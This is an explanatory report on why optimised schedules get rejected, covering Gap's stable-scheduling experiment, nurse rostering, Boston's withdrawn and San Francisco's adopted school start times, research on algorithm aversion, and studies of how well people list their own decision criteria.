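The depot average was within all three limits, but without steering, about a third of the conductors had too little attractive work or too much exposure to aggression. A depot can therefore meet the limits on average while many of its staff have good reason to complain. The simulation covered one depot and left out some of the rules for real rosters, so steering might help less in practice.

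### Unstable hours in shops

A bad schedule for shop workers may show up in staff turnover and sales, since they can rarely bring a country to a standstill. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) tested this with an experiment at the clothing chain Gap, which helped pay for the study.

Gap's software built schedules in a way common in retail. The company forecast each store's sales for the week and converted the forecast into a budget of working hours. The software then distributed the hours among staff according to when they had said they were available. Availability was a constraint, but the software did not favour giving people the same shifts as the week before. One part-time employee's published schedule ranged from 13 to 22.25 hours a week over four weeks, with some shifts starting at 5 am and another at 3:30 pm.

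The schedules also did not account for skill, so many managers changed them by hand. This was laborious because the software, PM, did not let them copy a schedule from one week to the next. One manager told the researchers, "I wish PM would remember who I'm plugging in where".

The experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Three of these had already tried out the new practices and continued with them. The researchers assigned the other 25 at random, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores. Gap required all 28 to publish schedules two weeks ahead, though three stores that kept losing their managers seldom did so. All 28 had also stopped using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. The treatment added five further practices:

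- standard start and end times for shifts across the store
- more consistent days and times for each person from week to week
- an informal guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core group
- an app for swapping shifts without going through a manager
- extra staff at fixed times, in the 13 treatment stores where an analysis suggested that this would raise sales

The scheduling software stayed the same, and managers in the treatment stores overrode part or all of its schedules more often than not.

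Schedules became only a little more stable. At the peak of the experiment, the chance that a person's shifts fell at the same time of day was 66% in treatment stores and 62% in control stores. Even so, Williams and colleagues estimated that the treatment raised median sales by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. They estimated that it brought in an extra $2.9 million in revenue over 35 weeks and cost about $31,200 in additional staff, not counting the time managers spent on the changes.

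A later analysis in the journal *Management Science* found a smaller increase in sales, of 3.3%, and a 1.8% saving in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. The two estimates of productivity agree closely, so that result seems more reliable than the original 7% for sales. But the stores adopted the practices as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stable hours from that of the app or the extra staff. The estimates are also bound to be rough because there were only 9 control stores.

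Williams and colleagues think that experienced staff explain part of the gain. Overall retention did not change, but the average tenure of people who quit the treatment stores fell by 10.8 months, so the stores were keeping more of their experienced employees. The researchers argue that scheduling algorithms leave out such hidden costs of instability. If so, Gap's software fell short even by the company's own standards. Gap appears to have lost money through the omission without knowing it, whereas management at NS had chosen to give up something the crews wanted.

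Unstable hours also had causes outside the software, which a better objective function would not have prevented. Changes in the number of customers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, and store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. Deliveries arrived with far more or fewer boxes than announced, promotions changed at the last minute, and visits by senior executives could require more than 100 extra hours of preparation.

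The experiment also did little to meet the staff's wish for more hours. About half of the part-time employees who answered the final survey said they would prefer more, with no significant difference between treatment and control stores. In the second quarter of 2016, when schedules were most stable, employees in the treatment stores worked about 90 minutes a week less than those in the control stores. An employee who needed the money might reasonably have preferred a less regular schedule with more hours.

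### Nurse rosters that stayed on paper

Researchers have published hundreds of methods for scheduling staff, many of them for nurses, but hospitals have used few of them. Kellogg and Walczak (2007), in *Nurse Scheduling*, checked whether nurse-scheduling systems from the research literature had been used, drawing on the original articles, email and telephone surveys, an industry database and a software catalogue. They found that only 30% had been used, and that academics had very little involvement in the systems that commercial vendors sold.

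That percentage is based on small numbers. Petrovic (2017) reports in *You have to get wet to learn how to swim* that Kellogg and Walczak examined 50 models from 1985 to 2005, and that hospitals had implemented 15 of them. Six of those were still in use in 2007. The other nine were no longer in use or their status was unknown. In 2017, Petrovic knew of no other study of this kind, and did not repeat the count because vendors generally don't disclose their methods.

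Petrovic concluded from a survey of vendors' advertised features that most commercial scheduling software still made little use of the research. Many packages helped managers to enter, display and report rosters but could not generate them. Airlines were an exception. Staff are their largest single cost, so many paid for specialised optimisers and saved a lot of money.

Low uptake is weak evidence that the models omitted what nurses cared about. A hospital may ignore a good model because no vendor sells it or nobody on the ward can maintain it. However, Petrovic questions whether the models capture all the issues that managers face when they assign people to shifts. For example, the models usually treat each person's skills as fixed, although staff learn.

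Some wards let nurses choose their own shifts within agreed rules. This practice, called self-rostering, began at a London hospital in the 1960s. It lets nurses act on criteria they don't have to state, such as a regular evening class or a dislike of working with a particular colleague. Petrovic cites a finding that rosters made this way within an electronic system needed fewer changes after approval. But wards have used self-rostering only on a small scale, and it can easily leave some shifts with too many nurses and others with too few.

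Human schedulers also used criteria that they never wrote down. Until recently, many institutions drew up their rosters on paper, and Petrovic notes that these undocumented rules put the rosters "beyond scrutiny". The rules could hide favouritism, but they could also contain years of knowledge about who needed which day off. A modeller who worked only from the written rules would leave out both the favouritism and the knowledge.

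## Why did Boston withdraw its optimised school start times, and what did San Francisco change?

In December 2017, Boston's public school district announced new start times for most of its schools, chosen with help from researchers and their optimiser, and withdrew them about two weeks later. In August 2021, San Francisco changed its schools' start times with help from two of the same researchers, and the new times lasted. The main criterion Boston's plan neglected seems to have been how far each school's start time would move. The researchers knew how to add this criterion to their model and had tried it out with the Boston district.

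### How the Boston model worked

Transport takes up more than a tenth of the Boston district's billion-dollar budget. One bus can serve schools that start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so a district that staggers its start times needs fewer buses. Because schools share buses, changing one school's start time can raise the cost of serving several others.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the model they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the district. The solver gives each school one start time from a list of permitted times. The objective function is a weighted sum of costs, and the district sets the weights. Some costs depend on one school's start time, such as a penalty for a high school that starts before 8:00. Others depend on the start times of a pair of schools, and the researchers used these to estimate how well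 the two schools could share buses.

For two bus trips, the cost is −1 if a bus can start the second as soon as it finishes the first, and it rises linearly to 0 as the gap between them reaches a set maximum. If the maximum is 40 minutes, a gap of 10 minutes gives −0.75. The sum of these costs is a rough measure of bus use that doesn't require planning every route for every possible set of start times.

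The solver improves a timetable by picking a few schools at random and finding the best times for them while the others stay fixed. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. On artificial districts, moving one school at a time gave nearly the best results, as long as the researchers ran the search from several starting points.

The district had begun consulting the public in 2016. By mid-November 2017, it had survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff and had met more than 300 people at 17 events, according to its presentation *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017). Bertsimas and colleagues list four goals that came out of the consultation:

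- have as many high-school students as possible start after 8:00
- have as few elementary-school pupils as possible finish after 4:00 pm
- give priority to schools with many pupils in special education
- spend the savings on transport in classrooms

The district also wanted to pursue these goals equitably, because the old start times favoured wealthier neighbourhoods. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. In December, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future start times should optimise the agreed criteria.

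By those criteria the plan was much better. It cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 pm from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would free as much as 18 million dollars for classrooms. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the additional saving at 12 million dollars a year.

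### The rejection

The district published the new times on Thursday, 7 December. Start times would change at 105 of its 125 schools, according to *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*, by the Boston radio station WBUR (2017). The median change was one hour. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. A petition against the plan had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning and eventually passed 8,000.

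Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the times on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the schedule would have met its academic goals but conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Boston kept the new bus routes that the same researchers had produced with an optimiser a few months earlier. Those routes had removed 50 buses and saved almost 5 million dollars a year, while the average pupil's ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Families evidently tolerated an algorithm's decisions that changed their mornings little.

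### What the protesters named

Many parents objected that the new times clashed with their working hours and would raise their childcare costs. Under the plan, Mendell Elementary School would have finished at 1:55 pm instead of 4:10 pm. One father, a lawyer who sometimes worked long days, told WBUR that his five-year-old would have to be at school for 11 hours a day, and that after-school care could cost parents thousands of dollars more. Other parents worried about early mornings. West notes in Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* that small children would have travelled to school in the dark for much of the year.

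None of the four goals penalised a 7:15 start or a 1:55 finish at an elementary school. Mendell's new hours counted as an improvement, because its pupils would no longer finish after 4:00. The high schools needed later slots in the bus schedule, and giving the early slots to younger children kept costs down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of trade.

Boston Public Schools listed six themes from the community conversations it held before choosing the times. Five correspond to the four goals and the commitment to equity, and the sixth was a need for more care before and after school. A plan that sent many children home two hours earlier increased this need. There was still a case for leaving it out of the timetable model, because a district can also meet the need by expanding its after-school programmes.

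One complaint did concern a goal in the model: the model included special needs, but may have given them too little weight or measured them badly. The Henderson School teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, and the district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many such children. The plan moved its start from 8:30 to 7:15. The father of a three-year-old with a feeding tube told WBUR that the family needed almost two hours to leave the house.

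The district had also asked parents and staff to rate start times at every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and least favourite 0, and gave parents twice as much weight as staff. They then calculated the cost of raising the average score and found that each additional point could require dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars.

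The district stopped using this score as an objective because every start time had supporters and critics at every school. Agreement was hard to find even on current times. At one elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite. The district had measured parents' preferred times and what it would cost to satisfy them, then decided to pursue other goals. NS management made a similar choice when it gave up variety for punctuality.

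### The size of the change

A rating of start times doesn't measure how hard it is to move from one to another. Suppose a parent rates 9:30 at 5 and 7:15 at 4. The ratings are close, but that parent may have arranged a job, a childminder and another child's journey around 9:30, and would have to rearrange all three. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) lists the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, among the plan's opponents. Its Boston branch would have had little reason to defend wealthy families' convenience. The objection was that poorer households had less flexibility and would find it hard to adjust.

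The researchers could have included the size of the change. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change from the current bell times" first among the objectives they had explored with the district. The model would add a penalty for each school given a new time, and the penalty could grow with the size of the change. But this objective was not among the four goals. If the final formula penalised change at all, the penalty can't have been large, since 84% of schools were given new times.

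In an invented example of such a penalty, an elementary school has 300 pupils and currently runs from 9:30 to 4:10. The times of all other schools are fixed. Each bus adds 1 point to a schedule's total, and each pupil who finishes after 4:00 adds 0.03 points. The optimal schedule is the one with the lowest total.

| Start | Finish | Buses | Pupils finishing after 4:00 | Total | Total with 0.05 points per minute of change |
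|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:15 | 1:55 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8.75 |
| 8:30 | 3:10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 9:30 | 4:10 | 2 | 300 | 11 | 11 |

The solver moves the school to 7:15 without the charge and to 8:30 with it. The 8:30 start takes three more buses but still gets every child out before 4:00. Any charge between 0.04 and 0.10 points per minute gives the same result. Above 0.10, the school stays at 9:30 and the late finishes remain.

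The same conflict would arise many times across a whole district. The Regulatory Review suggests that rerunning the optimisation with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at different schools, might have won more support but would have been less equitable. Ito (2018) points out in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the researchers could have added constraints against extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30 pm. Boston soon abandoned the project, so nobody found out whether parents would have accepted a milder plan.

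### A spreadsheet in San Francisco

In 2019, California passed a law barring high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools from starting before 8:00. San Francisco's district had to comply by autumn 2022, and its 133 schools started at up to 18 times. In December 2020, the district's chief of operations asked Arthur Delarue for help. Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had both worked on the Boston model, took on the project with Zhen Lian.

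This time they looked for schedules that were "good enough" rather than the best, as Delarue told his business school, UVA Darden. A much simpler estimate of transport costs let them compute a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes needed in Boston. The loss of precision probably mattered little. The researchers had already noted in Boston that enrolment changes from year to year, so a district needs only a rough idea of which start times will be cheaper.

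The researchers narrowed more than a septillion (10²⁴) possible schedules down to a few thousand good ones. They put these in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick the constraints they wanted and see the best schedules that met them. The officials could also see how a choice would affect transport costs, community preferences and existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). They could therefore see the disruption a schedule would cause, which none of Boston's four goals had covered.

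By April 2021, the district had chosen a schedule with start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could attend training together. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. It still used these start times in 2025–26, as SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* shows.

### Why fewer handovers may matter more than speed

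Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, explain their approach with a simple mathematical model of two teams. Officials understand the goals and limits of a school schedule but need researchers to compute one, and the researchers need the officials' knowledge of the district. Each team therefore keeps waiting for the other, and the model implies that reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster.

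Suppose, in an invented example, that officials have 40 questions, and each takes three days to pass to the researchers, enter into the model and discuss at the next meeting, plus 30 minutes of computing. The total is 120 days and 20 hours. An algorithm that answers in 30 seconds would save less than 20 hours, while a spreadsheet that lets officials answer 35 of the questions themselves would save 105 days. Officials are also more likely to ask casual "what if" questions when they don't have to wait three days for an answer, and these may reveal a criterion that nobody had thought to mention.

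Boston's experience fits this argument, since its researchers had explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and the district still chose a plan it had to withdraw. But we can't tell from San Francisco's experience how much the spreadsheet helped and how much speed did, because its researchers also had a faster algorithm and relied on it to let officials explore many schedules.

Accounts also differ on who used the tools. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), which tests language-model agents on a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, says that Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded. It says San Francisco's tools let principals and parents, as well as administrators, explore the options. UVA Darden and INFORMS mention only policymakers and district leaders. If parents hardly used the tools, the benefit must have come mainly from what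 officials knew about their schools, and much less from parents feeling included.

### What the survey found

In spring 2022, the district surveyed families and staff about the new times, but published figures for the survey's size differ. Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS gives nearly 28,000. Patel's research poster *Surprise?* (2023) reports 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank.

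These figures are compatible if the larger ones count the people invited. In that case, about 27,000 to 28,000 people received the survey and about 6,300 answered it, a response rate of roughly 23%. This is consistent with the rates Patel gives for individual schools, which ranged from under 10% to almost 50%. The verdict on the new times is therefore based on 5,773 ratings.

Parents' average rating was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Satisfaction depended heavily on whether parents got the start time they wanted. Those who got their first choice gave an average rating of 4.09, those who got their second gave 2.73, and those who got their third gave 1.84.

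People who answer a voluntary survey may differ from those who don't. Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population by characteristics such as ethnicity and special education, and the average rose by no more than 0.04. Reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't within the same group. However, satisfaction was slightly lower at schools with higher response rates, so there is no sign that satisfied families were more likely to answer.

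The size of the change seems to have mattered in San Francisco too. Patel found that even parents who got their first choice tended to be less satisfied when their school's start time changed. The estimate is rough because families at the same school usually experience the same change, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else about the school.

The district sent the survey only to elementary and kindergarten-to-eighth-grade schools (SFUSD, 2022). The survey therefore reached the kind of families who had protested most in Boston, but not families at high schools, whose start times were a main concern of the law.

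### Differences between the two cities

San Francisco's officials could tell parents that state law required later start times for older students, whereas Boston's had chosen to make the change. San Francisco's schools were also about to reopen after teaching online during the pandemic. Many families had to change their morning routines anyway, so a new start time was less disruptive. Delarue called it "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". Either the law or the reopening might have made the new times acceptable, even without a spreadsheet.

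San Francisco's schedule also had no start before 7:50, so no family faced the 7:15 start that angered parents in Boston. San Francisco settled its times about four months before they took effect, while Boston had announced its times about nine months ahead, so longer notice can't explain San Francisco's better reception.

Parents in the two cities also gave their reactions at different stages. Boston's parents protested against times they had only read about, while San Francisco's answered a survey after living with theirs for most of a school year. One mother at Boston's Henderson School, who was pleased that her three children would be home earlier, told WBUR that she expected things to work out for the other parents, but the city withdrew the plan before it was tried.

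## Is every rejection a sign of a missing criterion?

People can reject an optimised plan even when the model includes every criterion they care about. They may distrust any plan that comes from an algorithm, or object to the way officials reached the decision. They may lose out under the plan even though the model fully counted their interests. The plan may also be based on wrong data. Adding a criterion to the model would not solve any of these problems, so it helps to know why people object. The Regulatory Review reports that some signs at the Boston protests read "Families over algorithms", a slogan that could express several of these objections.

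### Distrust of algorithms

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five experiments on it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people used real business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. Each person had first seen 15 of a statistical model's forecasts compared with the true results, their own forecasts compared in the same way, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to 10 dollars.

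The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and nearly twice as large on a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four experiments that compared the groups, this held even for people who had seen the model outperform the human.

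These people rejected the model even though it left out nothing that affected their bonus, which depended only on accuracy, the model's aim. A roster is different because there is no true result to check it against. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines the bias in terms of algorithms that do better at "a specified goal". If that goal leaves out something the nurses care about, refusing the roster may be good judgement.

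People are much more willing to use a model when they have a little control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model's forecasts of school test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could make no adjustment, 68% when they could adjust by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when they could adjust by up to 10. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts more than they wanted different forecasts.

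Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and forecasts of bicycle rentals. Letting participants adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Charts of how the model worked made little difference (63.9% with them, 60.2% without), although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. This is weak evidence against the view that Boston's parents would have accepted the algorithm if it had been explained better, and predicting bike rentals for a bonus is very different from accepting a change to a child's school day.

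These results make it harder to infer a missing criterion from a rejection. Suppose a ward manager rejects a roster, gets permission to change it, and then accepts it. The changes may have supplied something the model left out, or the permission alone may have been enough. The content of the changes is better evidence than the acceptance. If the manager keeps removing quick returns, the model probably has no criterion for them, whereas a few small changes with no pattern suggest that the manager wanted control.

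Part of the aversion may be a dislike of whatever is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. When the description presented human officers as the established method, people rated the algorithm's mistake at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical mistake at 4.23. When it presented algorithms as the established method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, which narrowed the gap from 0.78 to 0.31. An optimised schedule nearly always replaces an established one, so it faces this bias whatever its contents.

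On average, the aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' reactions to AI, from 76,142 people, and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, the typical response to a human is more favourable than about 58% of responses to AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They also found that the effect depends strongly on context and often on how researchers study it. An effect of that size would not by itself produce a strike or a petition with 8,000 signatures.

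MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another review, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only where they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. The second condition makes it hard to tell distrust of AI from a missing criterion. A nurse who feels that an algorithm can't grasp her circumstances may be prejudiced against algorithms in general, or may have noticed that the model has no data on her last train home. People in different positions can also disagree about whether a task is personal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of screening job applications, which a recruiter may see as impersonal and an applicant as very personal. Managers and nurses probably disagree about rosters in the same way.

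### Process, losers and wrong data

More than 80 people signed up to complain at a Boston School Committee meeting in December 2017, according to the public broadcaster WGBH. Many objected to the new start times, including a mother who described small children at a bus stop at 6:30 in the morning. Others objected to how the district had made the decision. In the opinion piece *BPS Parent*, Karp, the father of a disabled pupil, quotes a parent who complained that "you can't ask us what we want, then do what you want". He adds that the parents' council for special education heard of the policy only two days before the announcement.

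No criterion can express an objection of this second kind, because criteria rank solutions, and a timetable chosen after proper consultation may be identical to one imposed without it.

A conflict of interest can also remain when the model includes every relevant criterion. Suppose a ward needs one of two nurses on Christmas night, and both want it off. Even if the model gives both wishes full weight, one nurse must work. Likewise, some Boston schools had to take early bus slots unless the district paid for more buses. Bertsimas later said that parents whose own children lose out find it "hard to see the big picture", as K-12 Dive reports. That is uncharitable to parents who see the overall benefit but object to their own children being the ones affected. Some conflicts do involve a missing criterion, though. The nurse who works this Christmas may accept it if the model accounts for who worked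 last year.

Data errors cause some rejections, and they are the easiest cause to check for. If the roster has a nurse working during her approved leave, someone should check the leave records before asking about her preferences.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these explanations. The table gives the answers one would expect if a single cause were at work.

| Cause of the rejection | Can the objector name a feature that would change the verdict? | Does adding it to the model move the optimum? | Do people accept the new solution? | Would they accept the same plan from a human planner? |
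|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distrust of algorithms | Often not | Perhaps, if they name one | No | Yes |
| Objection to the process | They name a step in the decision | No | Only after a better process | Only if that planner consulted them |
| Conflict of interest | Yes, their own result | Only by moving the burden | The objector does, but others refuse | No |
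| Wrong data | They name a false fact | Correcting the fact does | Yes | No |

The second question identifies missing criteria that don't change the optimum. In the example of the four rosters, a nurse may object to roster A because of its six quick returns. Adding quick returns to the model moves the optimum to C if avoiding each one is worth 100 euros, but leaves it at A if the value is 20 euros. In the 20-euro case, the omission didn't produce the roster she dislikes, and she and the ward disagree about what avoiding a quick return is worth.

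Acceptance of a new solution is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have just been consulted may accept almost any slightly different solution. A hospital could check this by consulting two groups of wards in the same way, then giving one group the revised roster and the other the original. The last question also needs an experiment, because people are poor judges of what they would have accepted from someone else. The planner could tell half the staff, chosen at random, that a person drew up the roster. This would deceive them unless a person really had produced the same roster.

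The Dutch railway crews clearly pass the first two tests. They named variety and a fair share of the unpleasant lines, and limits on both changed the duties that TURNI produced. They accepted the new duties, which came from the same program as the old ones, so distrust of algorithms explains little. The third test is less clear, because the crews had also helped to write the new rules, and many had suspected management's motives from the start. The dispute wasn't purely a conflict of interest, since the plan went through even though it left some depots worse off. A missing criterion and a bad process both seem to have mattered, and we can't tell from this case whether either alone would have caused a strike.

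The evidence from Boston is less complete. Parents readily named the features they objected to, above all very early starts, early finishes and the size of the change. A penalty for changing start times would probably have changed the optimal plan, since the plan altered them at 84% of schools. But the district never offered a revised plan, so the third test has no result. On the fourth, families tolerated bus routes from the same researchers' optimiser, and they would surely also have complained about childcare if a human planner had moved a school from 9:30 to 7:15. A missing criterion, a real conflict over the good slots and anger at the process all remain possible reasons for the rejection. San Francisco's later success doesn't show which of them mattered, because officials there had different tools as well as a milder schedule.

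### When the model does include what people want

San Francisco's school district had earlier assigned children to schools with an algorithm built entirely around families' stated preferences. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) studied why it failed. From 2011, families ranked as many schools as they liked. If a school had too few places, siblings of current pupils came first, followed by children from areas whose schools had the lowest test scores.

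The district used a variant of top trading cycles. The standard method links each child to their favourite school with places left, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the links form a closed loop, each child in it gets the school they are linked to, and the process repeats with the remaining children. No other assignment could give one child a school they prefer without giving another child a worse one. Families also can't gain by misstating their preferences.

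The district's first goal was to reverse racial isolation in its schools. By 2018, segregation had increased, and that December the school board voted to replace the system. The algorithm had no term for integration. It satisfied families' rankings, which differed by race and income, so matching them more closely could not be expected to mix the schools. The priority for children from low-scoring areas came closest to a remedy, but it worked only if their families applied to schools with more resources.

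These children did very well by the algorithm's measure. In 2017, 96% of the kindergarten applicants with this priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. Yet the children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% for other children. The priority probably helped, since the average for their neighbourhood schools was 31.6%, but a large gap remained.

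Robertson and colleagues attribute part of the gap to circumstances that a ranking doesn't record. One parent, who had no car and a child with special needs, recalled an official suggesting a school three blocks uphill. A family in that position ranks the schools it can reach, and the algorithm treats that list as the family's preferences. Families with the priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, while other families ranked 11.6. Those with the priority may have had less time for research, or may just have been confident of getting a place. None of the 13 parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and some families ranked schools strategically although they had nothing to gain by it. The interviews included few low-income families, so they are a poor guide to how families with the priority chose schools.

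The system did omit one of the district's criteria. Adding it would have meant overriding some families' choices, so the omission involved a conflict between the district's interests and those of the families.

### Should every preference count?

An omitted criterion, as defined here, matters to somebody affected, but that doesn't mean the model ought to include it. Boston's start times show why people disagree about whether it should.

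Elementary schools in Boston's richer neighbourhoods tended to start later; Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Superintendent Chang told the December meeting that 10% of white students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students, WGBH reports. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates in the district's survey of preferred times. A model that added up the answers would have given the most weight to families who already had the better times.

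A penalty for changing start times would have had a similar effect. Suppose one school starts at 8:30 and a poorer one at 7:15, and they could swap without needing more buses. At 0.05 points per minute, moving both schools by 75 minutes adds a penalty of 7.5 points. If the swap is worth 5 points under the district's equity goal, the solver would make it only without the penalty. With the penalty, families at the first school keep the later start because they already have it.

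People who reject a solution to keep what they have may have little claim to it. Boston's 1990 policy put schools into three tiers that were supposed to rotate through the start times every five years, but the district never enforced this, and most schools kept the times they got in 1990. Preferences can also come from prejudice, and an algorithm that satisfies them gives that prejudice official force. In online discussions that Robertson and colleagues analysed, San Francisco parents wrote that better-off families unfairly dismissed many good schools, sometimes because of thinly veiled racist and class stereotypes.

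The case for including a preference for stability is that disruption does harm, including to people who are not well off. The Boston branch of the NAACP and a lawyers' civil rights group opposed the plan because its burdens "would fall disproportionately on families of color", according to a joint statement quoted by Karp. People also still hold the preference when a model leaves it out. In Boston they petitioned against the plan, and the old, unequal times stayed in place. A modeller who quietly drops preferences that seem undeserved is also making a political choice without having been elected to make it.

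Equality was itself in dispute. According to The Regulatory Review, about 54% of students of all ages in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00 under the plan, whereas even among white students only 39% had done so before. Among elementary pupils, the groups would have shared the early starts more equally, but the proportion starting before 8:00 would have risen in every group, to just under half. Karp objected that the plan achieved parity "by reducing resources for everyone", which is fair about the elementary schools but wrong about the high schools.

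The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile if the disruption of changing is separated from the benefit of a good slot. Rearranging childcare disrupts families mostly in the first year, while a later start benefits them every year. A permanent charge for change treats the disruption as if it lasted as long as the benefit. If the district halved the charge each year, the charge for the swap in the example would be 3.75 points in the second year, and the solver would make the swap. The district could also set a higher charge for families with the least room to adjust, but it would need something other than a voluntary survey to identify them. Either way, the school board would have to decide openly how much stability is worth, and the families at 8:30 might still refuse.

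## Can people list in advance what matters to them?

The most direct way to find a missing criterion is to ask the people affected before running the solver. They can usually name about half of what matters to them. Telling them that their list is incomplete and pooling several people's lists both bring out more criteria, but some stay missing even then.

### Lists, ticks and matches

The figure of about half comes from three experiments with business students, which Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) report in *Generating Objectives*. Their term "objective" means whatever a person wants to achieve by a decision, which this report calls a criterion.

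In the first experiment, MBA students imagined choosing a business school again, a decision they had all made recently. Each student wrote down every relevant criterion they could think of, then read a master list of 28 criteria, such as location and the availability of electives, and ticked those that mattered to them. Finally, the students matched the items they had ticked with the ones they had written down. A ticked item without a match was a criterion the student recognised as relevant but had not thought of.

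Sixty-two students filled in the forms correctly. They ticked 13.6 criteria on average, of which they had thought of 6.0 and missed 7.6. 71% had missed at least one of the five criteria they ranked as most important, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

In the second experiment, executive MBA students ranked their criteria by email a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time 79% had missed one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important one. The third experiment used students who were still looking for a summer internship. They had a week to write their lists, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

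| Decision | Students | Criteria ticked | Thought of unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Laziness doesn't seem to explain the gaps. If it did, the students with the shortest lists would have missed the most, but in the first experiment there was no such pattern. A week of thinking about a decision that would affect their careers didn't give the internship students fuller lists either.

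### Do people tick things they don't care about?

A list of 28 sensible-sounding items may tempt people to tick some that hardly matter to them. The students left about half the items unticked, so they weren't agreeing to everything, but the third experiment gives a better test. About five days after ticking, each student rated the importance of the ticked items from 1 to 9. For comparison, the researchers added mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned, and improving communication skills, which only five had ticked.

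On average, the students rated the criteria they had thought of 7.4 and those they had missed 6.8. Communication skills got 4.7 and mentoring 2.9. If students had ticked items just to look thorough, the missed criteria should have scored much closer to 4.7.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because people may rate something highly to be consistent with having ticked it. Every student had ticked the missed criteria, but most had not ticked the two added items. A fairer test would have put mentoring on the master list and counted how many students ticked it.

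The rankings suggest a larger difference in importance than the ratings do. Students in the first experiment had missed 56% of the items they ticked, so if importance made no difference, they would have missed 2.8 of their top five on average, but they missed 1.4. People tend to think of their most important criteria first, but not consistently enough for a modeller to rely on their first list alone.

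The number of criteria missed also depends on how finely the master list divides them. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing one's résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers. A student who wrote down one and matched it only once would count as having missed the other, though a model probably wouldn't need both. However, students were generous in their matching. One matched an enjoyable environment with making good networking contacts.

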